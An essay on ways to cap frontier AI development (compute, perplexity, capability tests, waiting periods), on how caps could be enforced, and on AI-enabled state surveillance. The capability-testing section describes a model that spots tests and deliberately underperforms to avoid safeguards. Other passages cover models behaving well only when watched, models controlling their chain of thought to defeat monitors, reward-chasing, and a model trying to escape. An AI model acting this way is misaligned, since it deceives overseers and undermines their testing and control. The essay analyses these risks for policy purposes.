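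Pachocki proposes a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. More limits would follow. In its later post, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, to use alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

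The main advantage of a perplexity cap over a compute cap is that better training methods would not weaken it. Pachocki thinks that, as early as 2027, AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Each improvement would let developers build a stronger model under a fixed compute cap. A perplexity cap would still hold them to the same limit, but reaching it would cost less, so more developers could afford to.

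Its main weakness is that it ignores what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering Pachocki on the company's behalf.

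A second report from the Chinese site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, so a perplexity cap would have treated all three as equals. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its own index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two scales may differ a little, but the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about a year and a half of progress with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

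Pachocki anticipated part of this, acknowledging that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity. He answers that later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created, and that the surprising new abilities come from pretraining. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the scores of OpenAI's own models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that time came from other things. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A perplexity cap set in 2023 would have had little effect for three years and then suddenly a large one.

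A cap could even make models behave worse. Kaplan warns that developers who cannot improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a perplexity cap might produce models that are just as capable but worse behaved. Kaplan adds that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

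Perplexity is easier to defend as a measure of monitorability than as a measure of capability. Kaplan concedes that a model with better pretraining can do more reasoning internally, outside the chain of thought that a monitor could read. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the contents of its chain of thought when asked. If strong pretraining is what makes a model hard to monitor, then OpenAI has a good reason to tie its first limit to pretraining, and o3's high score on an index of general ability doesn't weaken that reason. But OpenAI also describes perplexity as a measure of intelligence, and Kaplan's figures undermine that claim.

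Regulators would also struggle to compare laboratories. Pachocki's scores measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test without a copy of that code. Microsoft obtained permission to use it, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The two scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way, but other laboratories divide it differently.

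The model in the earlier example needed 6 bits in all to predict a text of four tokens. If another model also needs 6 bits for the same text but divides it into three tokens, it averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the text equally well. Dividing the total bits by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference. If the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte in future, along with different test data. Even then, laboratories would have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

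Kaplan adds that companies could easily manipulate a loss limit once they had a reason to. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap would penalise good scores. To stay within the limit, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining, so that the model did badly on a test made of code, and teach it to program afterwards.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki also expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a regulator that lowered the limit by 0.05 each time would allow a bigger jump in capability at every step.

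### Tested capability

Amodei would rather have the authorities look at what a model can do. His November essay names five principles for legislation, and the fullest account of them is in Japanese, in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Developers must assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as at general release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
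2. A government agency, or a third party that it approves, must test models and audit developers. The authorities may block a model's release, training or internal use if its risks are unacceptable to society.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the company with access close to that of its employees.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency may extend the wait.
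5. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer must meet safety and security standards to match, or the authorities may stop its training or deployment.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* described these proposals as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but also quoted critics who want a ban.

Capability thresholds, in the last item, depend on the testing in the second. Anthropic's June framework named four areas to test: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. It proposed reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually moving from compute to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute as methods improve. A model that can break into a power station's computers crosses a capability threshold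 whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

However, testers can only measure the abilities that a model displays. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model could complete 70 per cent of them, but it recognises that it is being tested in 40 per cent of cases and deliberately fails those. It scores 42 per cent and avoids the extra safeguards. Testers can make this harder by disguising the tasks or by giving the model extra training on them to see whether its score jumps, but they have to suspect a problem first.

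Pachocki expects models below 0.70 to become still more aware of tests and of training, and the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. This may be a bigger problem for safety standards than for capability thresholds. To appear harmless on a capability test, a model would have to fail at a task it could do, which testers who knew its other abilities might find suspicious. To pass a test of good behaviour, it would only have to behave well while people were watching.

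Tests also become obsolete. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models were getting nearly full marks on the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. New models also acquire abilities that nobody has written a test for, so a threshold can only protect against dangers that someone has already thought of. Someone must keep replacing the tests, which makes a capability threshold more expensive to run than a compute cap.

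Using a broad index is one way to avoid guessing which abilities will matter. Kaplan suggests a mixed system that includes measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. An index score is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6 but thinks the true value could plausibly lie between 133.0 and 138.0. At 14 points a year, that 5-point range is more than four months of progress, so two competent testers could disagree about whether such a model had exceeded the cap. An average could also hide a model's skill at designing viruses if the model was mediocre at most other things, so an index cannot replace tests of particular dangers.

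Timing is another difficulty, because a developer can't test a model until training has begun. Perplexity and compute may help with this, even for people who reject them as caps. Kaplan says that laboratories can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the authorities could use such forecasts to decide when to demand tests.

The results also depend on who does the testing. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that lawmakers could write risk report requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and kept a separate policy for its own use. He also thinks laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. These objections would also apply to perplexity scores, but a compute total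 is harder to fake.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a form of pacing, which Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

Anthropic is trying a short version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Anthropic had also planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but has put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is continuing smaller research projects in the meantime.

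How much a wait slows a laboratory depends on how often it produces new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post, dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September and Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days apart. The unreleased models that Anthropic disclosed in December suggest a similar pace, since 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) dates them to August, September and November. A wait could add at most its full length to each cycle, if all work on the next model stopped until the wait ended. The table shows this upper limit for a laboratory that produces a new model every 48 days and for one that does so every 180 days.

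| Wait | New model every 48 days | New model every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Every 62 days (23% fewer models a year) | Every 194 days (7% fewer) |
| 60 days | Every 108 days (56% fewer) | Every 240 days (25% fewer) |
| 90 days | Every 138 days (65% fewer) | Every 270 days (33% fewer) |

The real effect would be much smaller, because engineers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast, then on each day of the wait they do 1/s of the work they could have done with it. A wait of W days therefore delays the next model by W × (1 − 1/s) days, provided that the wait ends before the next model is ready.

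If s is 1.25, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than three days and a 60-day wait delays it by 12. With a new model every 48 days, extending the wait to 90 days would add no further delay, because the engineers could finish the next model in 60 days using only the old one. If s is 2, the 60-day and 90-day waits cause delays of 30 and 45 days. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled reflects the help of AI in general, and much of that help would still be available from the previous model. So s is probably well below 2 at present, and the proposed waits would slow Anthropic by days or a few weeks per model.

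This is less of a criticism than it appears, because Amodei intends the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As AI does more of the research, s rises and the wait slows the developer more. In the extreme case where a new model could build its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would permit about four successors a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would permit about 24, so it would do little to stop the process.

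A waiting period limits the number of rounds but not the size of each improvement. If each new model were a greater advance than the last, capability could still accelerate with only four rounds a year. The agency's power to extend the wait would help, if its staff could tell in time that a model needed longer.

Developers could also avoid triggering the waiting period. Amodei's rule applies to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so a laboratory could divide a large improvement into several modest ones. It could also use a model that was nearly finished but still officially in training. The exemption for safety research creates another loophole, because better methods of training a model to follow instructions also tend to make it more useful for research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company saw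 the original November date for pretraining, so nobody can verify the delay. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection by putting an agency in charge of the wait, but the agency would still have to classify research that improves both safety and capability.

### The four yardsticks side by side

| Yardstick | What it measures | Who would measure it | How a developer could get round it | How long it would hold |
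|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer, with checks on chips and power | Distil a larger model, or spend more compute on reasoning after training | Allows 9 times as much effective compute after two years at g = 3, and 36 times at g = 6 |
| Perplexity | How well a pretrained model predicts unseen text | The developer, until laboratories share a test text and a common unit | Rely on reinforcement learning, or keep material like the test out of pretraining | Unaffected by cheaper pretraining, but misses later gains, and equal steps may allow larger leaps |
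| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks or a broad index | An agency, approved testers or evaluators inside the company | Write weak risk reports, or overlook a model that hides its abilities | Unaffected by cheaper training, but someone must keep replacing the tests |
| Waiting period | Days before a new model may help to build the next | The developer at present, and an agency under Amodei's proposal | Divide improvements into small steps, or describe capability work as safety work | The number of rounds a year stays fixed, but each round may bring a larger gain |

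## Enforcing a cap, and who would be exempt

A developer could ignore a compute limit, a perplexity score, a capability test or a waiting period if nobody checked. Developers now do most of the checking themselves, and Anthropic's six-week delay illustrates how little outsiders can learn from that.

### A pause that nobody can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the actual start of pretraining will be almost as hard to see, because the data centre would be busy anyway. While a company waits, it can use the same chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or give its existing models more reinforcement learning. Even someone reading the electricity meter might not notice when pretraining starts.

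The best outside evidence of Anthropic's delay is its S-1, the form a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the form on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this scornful blogger believes Anthropic delayed something. But the form gave investors no dates to check, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to end the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work, which outsiders can't easily check either.

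A sincere pause may also be hard to keep up. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, explains that a company which stops for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time, so a company that paused would fall further behind just as pausing became more important. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

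### From finding chips to punishing offenders

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the fullest plan for checking developers from outside. They assume that the United States and China would lead the coalition and would not trust each other. Officials would enforce the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

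Governments would first have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In Persuasion, Miotti adds that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for them through supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. They don't think governments can wait for new chips to outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Large cloud companies would mostly have to complete paperwork, while anyone the authorities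 suspected of hiding chips would face a criminal investigation.

Owners would then have to register their chips and move them into monitored buildings. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore make a secret run above the ban very slow. It would also apply to universities, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence, and they could no longer keep machines above the limit on their own premises.

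Inspectors would next determine what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are running a finished model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually show this remotely. Such methods are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software. Until these methods work, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the machines. If a developer had permission for a medium-sized run, inspectors would also check that it used only approved training methods. This is the most intrusive step for companies, since the inspectors might answer to a rival state and would work beside trade secrets and customer data. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak.

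To enforce the draft's restrictions on research into better algorithms, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence on them and encourage colleagues to report them. Scher and colleagues want these methods to be non-invasive, but this is probably the most intrusive part of the plan for individuals, since inspectors can count chips without questioning anyone about their ideas.

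Punishment begins with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls. If those fail, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or even an attack on a data centre. Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but they can't stop a country that expels the inspectors and starts training openly. Such a country might need little time if it already had the chips. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan to decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected it to keep today's AI in use.

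They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this enforcement system. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. This is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology would see a real increase in state power to prevent an imaginary danger.

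### Inspectorates, treaties and bans

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed an international inspectorate before MIRI's draft did. The new authority would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt its rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries would then make them law. Projects well below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, an early form of pacing.

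In "Governance of superintelligence" (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever opposed trying to stop superintelligence. They thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they haven't explained how the world could keep to that choice without the surveillance they warned about.

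The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that possess nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire any. IAEA inspectors mainly check the states that made that promise. An AI treaty on this model would cap most of the world and exempt a few great powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development, took principles from both treaties, although only the nuclear treaty exempts some members. MIRI's draft is closer to the chemical convention because the United States and China would bind themselves. But those two would also be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and would have the most influence over changes to its limits.

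Other campaigners have started with national law. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement around the ban. He counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a federal ban, and the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed similar legislation with the support of Miotti's group, ControlAI. Both were still proposals when Sam Raus attacked them on the conservative site Townhall. Their prospects are uncertain at best, because a federal ban would have to pass both houses of Congress, and a backbench MP's bill rarely passes in Britain unless the government makes time for it.

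Raus objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. This is a serious problem for a ban that relies on the word alone, because a court couldn't convict a developer until the forbidden system existed, and perhaps not even then. Raus also expects China to ignore the rules while a ban restricts the United States. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban in one country wouldn't be enough, and think even a joint pause by the United States and China would need worldwide enforcement.

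The US government has already shown that it can control who uses a model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. Fortune found few rules and little transparency behind these decisions. It is less clear that the government could stop training. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, believes Washington could require companies to pace their work today, with very little preparation. One of its readers replied that no law gives anybody this power, so an agency would have to find authority in an existing statute or wait for Congress to pass a new one. The reader seems right, at least about export controls, because these concern what foreign countries and nationals may obtain.

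A new statute might not settle much by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a framework that OpenAI published in June and found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or choose assessors. If Congress passed such a law, states could lose their rules long before the federal system was ready to replace them.

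### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected dangerous technology with worldwide surveillance before OpenAI did. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because they need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

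His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

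1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that nearly everybody condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

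Bostrom divides vulnerabilities into four types, and the last column of the table applies each to AI. He gives the race to superintelligence as a possible case of Type 2a. The other three parallels are extrapolations from his definitions.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | A possible parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | An open-weight model that helps one person make a deadly virus |
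| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something that could devastate civilisation | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Developers who launch unsafe systems because they fear a rival will do so first |
| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage, and the total is devastating | A much worse form of global warming | Companies that each hand a little more control to AI, as in Ball's argument |
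| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A superintelligence that everybody wrongly agreed was safe |

Bostrom thinks that most ordinary remedies give only partial protection. Governments can discourage particular lines of research, but stopping technological progress in general would itself be a catastrophe. Even if making people kinder halved the apocalyptic residual, he thinks the risk from Type 1 might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some technologies would need just one willing person to cause a catastrophe. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction, and he finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

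If the ingredients for an attack are widely available, states would have to detect preparations and stop them. To show how far this might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everybody on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person a year.

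Surveillance of citizens does little about Type 2a, where the danger comes from states. Preventing that danger requires what Bostrom calls effective global governance, a reliable way to make states cooperate. Some dangers require both surveillance and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, so other states would need a way to make it do so.

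Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and leaves others to weigh the drawbacks. The ones he mentions include despots who become safe from rebellion and a world government that adopts a bad ideology, with no rival state left to show a better way. Because a threat might appear within days, he considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for a later government. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, but doesn't know how likely this is to succeed. He would begin with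 narrower measures, such as closer supervision of some biology laboratories.

Critics have replied that heavy surveillance and policing may radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Others say that no person or group can end the semi-anarchic condition, so there is little point in asking whether anyone should. The history Bostrom recounts gives this objection some support, since the superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and still achieved only limited disarmament. But the objection is about feasibility, and does not show that the hypothesis is false.

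A cap on AI training does not currently require anything like the Panopticon, because a frontier model takes thousands of chips and governments can watch the buildings that hold them. But if algorithmic progress continues at about threefold a year, in six years a developer could match a model that takes 10,000 chips today by training on about 14 similar chips for the same length of time. That is fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty lets anyone keep privately. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary computers or give up on the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections are possible and think they would be morally wrong, which is their main reason for restricting research now. Someone who accepts a cap but rejects controls on research should therefore expect either the cap to fail or surveillance to grow.

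### Watching the regulator

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Brivael Le Pogam's objection to Amodei's November essay. Le Pogam, a co-founder of Argil, which makes AI video tools, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

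The best reply available to Amodei is that his regulator would have a narrow job. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework covers only very large developers and four kinds of catastrophic risk. An official couldn't use it to shut down a small company or to punish a chatbot for its political opinions. In November, Amodei added that federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees strongly with both points. With both in place, the public would have other protection if the federal agency were captured or lazy.

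These limits only partly answer Le Pogam. They reduce the number of companies that an official could mistreat, but the remaining few hold the strongest models. An official could still favour one of them, or demand private use of a model in return for approving its release. Le Pogam's complaint about competition also still applies, though less strongly. A start-up would be free of the rules while it was small, but would face the full testing and waiting requirements just as it tried to catch the leaders.

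A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October, contained a stricter safeguard. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This would restrain officials well, but it would make a very poor cap, because the model usually exists by the time a risk is imminent. Rodriguez makes a similar complaint about safety checkpoints, since hackers could steal a model that is already close to dangerous, or the model might try to escape. Amodei's November principles would let the authorities act earlier, but based on forecasts, which are harder for a judge to test.

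### Exemptions for the state

Even a regulator with good judges behind it may have no authority over the army or the intelligence services. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. If the police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The exemption rests on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and governments also have practical reasons to keep their defences secret. But the exemption depends on the word "exclusively", and the government that wants to use a system will usually be the first to decide whether its purpose is national security.

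Amodei's framework raises the same problem in another way. As Quartz describes them, its rules would cover models that companies develop, so they would not apply to a model that a government trained in its own laboratory. This narrow scope would spare small businesses from regulation, but it would also leave the public unprotected from the state.

After t years, the gap between the state and the public on Epoch AI's index is the state's initial lead plus t times the difference between the state's yearly gain and the yearly rise in the public's cap. The table shows the gap after two years, assuming no initial lead.

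| State's yearly gain | Yearly rise in the public's cap | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0 | 30 points |
| 15 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 5 points | 0 | 10 points |
| 30 points | 0 | 60 points |

The first row assumes that the state's systems keep improving at roughly the recent pace of the whole frontier while the public's do not improve. A gap of 30 points is about the difference between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026. GPT-4 could answer questions and write short programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 could work through a software project for hours. Two years of an uneven cap would therefore leave citizens about as far behind their government as someone who had missed nearly three years of AI progress, because progress over those three years was slower on average than the recent pace.

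A state on its own may not be able to match the recent pace. Companies paid for it with money from investors who expected to sell the results to the public, and a cap would remove those customers. Unless the government replaced that money, the state's yearly gain might be closer to the 5 points in the third row. But if AI speeds up AI research, a well-funded state programme could approach the last row. Fist and Khan describe the same mechanism inside companies, which already use their best models for weeks or months before release. They warn that faster progress would turn this delay into a much greater imbalance of power. At 15 points a year, a three-month delay gives a company a lead of about 4 points.

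An index score doesn't measure what the state could do with its lead. People under a cap would not be helpless, because developers could still make the permitted models cheaper, which would let the public run more copies. But if the state has more money and chips, it can do this too.

A cap could bind governments as well. If everyone obeyed it, the state's lead over others would shrink to whatever came from earlier access, better data and more chips. But a national regulator would struggle to enforce this, because it belongs to the same government it would have to inspect. Its staff would need to enter secret buildings belonging to much more powerful agencies, and the head of government could often replace the official who sent them.

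Foreign inspectors have a better motive to find violations. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would each try hard to prove that the other side was hiding a training run. If either side succeeded, the other country's citizens would learn that their government had broken the cap. A rival power may be the only party with both the will and the resources to protect people from their own state, though it is odd to rely on one for this.

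That protection has limits. China has no reason to care if Washington uses a permitted model to watch Americans, and the reverse is also true, so the inspectors would probably ignore everything below the ceiling. The two governments could also agree to raise the ceiling for their own security services, since each might like an advantage over its own citizens. Scher and colleagues list secret state projects among the ways their agreement could fail, and add that leaders who suspected one might cancel the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

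Past treaties are only modestly encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the five recognised nuclear powers can veto any action there. A large data centre is easier to find than a store of nerve agent, so inspectors might do better at checking an AI cap, but punishing the United States or China would be no easier than it is now.

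A government might accept a narrower rule that exempts the military from limits on release but not from the limit on training. The military could then keep a dangerous model secret and use it for defence. The state would have earlier and wider access than its citizens, but nobody could legally build anything above the ceiling. Inspectors would still have to count the chips in military data centres, and a government with something to hide would be the least willing to let them in.

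## How AI could remove the limits on state surveillance and coercion

Even if a cap bound every army, governments could still use the permitted models on their own citizens. So far, the labour that close surveillance takes has protected most people from it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about police who had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Coercion has also needed people, for example to make arrests. AI can already read messages, and it may reduce the labour needed for both surveillance and coercion, though it cannot yet do physical tasks such as forcing entry to a home.

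### The staff a police state needed

By the 1980s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population, according to the historian Jens Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*. His *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* puts its full-time staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so the Stasi employed one in every 180.

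The Stasi also relied on part-time informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) estimates that in the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees (0.5 per cent of the population) and 175,000 informers (1.05 per cent), together about one person in 65. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported an estimate of 189,000 informers for 1989.

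Only about half of the full-time staff did operational work. In the mid-1980s, 22 per cent were guards, and 6.7 per cent, or roughly 6,000 people, did typing. The officers who did the core political work made up 15 per cent, or about one for every 1,200 inhabitants.

The historian Gary Bruce describes how this worked in one outlying district, Perleberg, in an essay collected in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014). Eighteen operational officers and about 600 informers covered some 90,000 people. In 1984 the officers held 2,430 meetings with informers, who wrote more than 5,000 reports. Each officer had about 280 reports to read, on top of recruiting informers and running cases. The Stasi rewarded officers for the number of meetings and recruits, so many reports were probably not worth reading. At least 40 per cent of the district's monitoring operations began with opened mail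 or tips from people such as school principals and factory managers, rather than with informers' reports.

So even the Stasi had to ration its attention. In the same collection, Gieseke calls the idea that it totally penetrated society misleading. From 1961 on, 70 to 80 per cent of arrests were of people who had tried to leave the country. Workers who grumbled about wages or told political jokes mostly went unpunished, as long as they did not organise.

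The Stasi had a great deal of information about the East German government's opponents by October 1989, but this did not save the government, which lacked people willing to shoot. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting there did not fire on them.

### From collecting data to acting on it

Surveillance involves five steps, and technology has made some of them cheap much earlier than others.

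| Step | How the Stasi did it | What computers had changed before language models | What language models add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Informers, opened letters, tapped telephones | Phones, cameras, banks and social media record people constantly | Little, apart from making more of the material usable |
| Join | Clerks matched paper files | Databases match records that share a name or number | Matching of messy records with no shared number |
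| Infer | Officers read reports and formed a judgement | Keyword searches and statistical scores | Reading of ordinary language in context |
| Flag | An officer opened a case | An automatic alert, often with no explanation | A written summary with reasons |
| Act | Interrogation, dismissal, arrest | Automatic refusals, such as a blocked ticket or a cancelled visa | Paperwork, but no physical force |

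The Stasi needed staff for every step of surveillance. Once people carried phones, collecting and linking data took little labour, and the main limit became working out what the data meant. Suppose officials want to know who is organising a march. A search for the word "protest" returns journalists, students writing essays and people complaining about traffic, but misses the organiser who wrote "same place on Saturday, bring the paint". An officer who read the whole conversation would probably understand it, but no state has enough officers to read every conversation. A language model can read them all, including those in slang or other languages.

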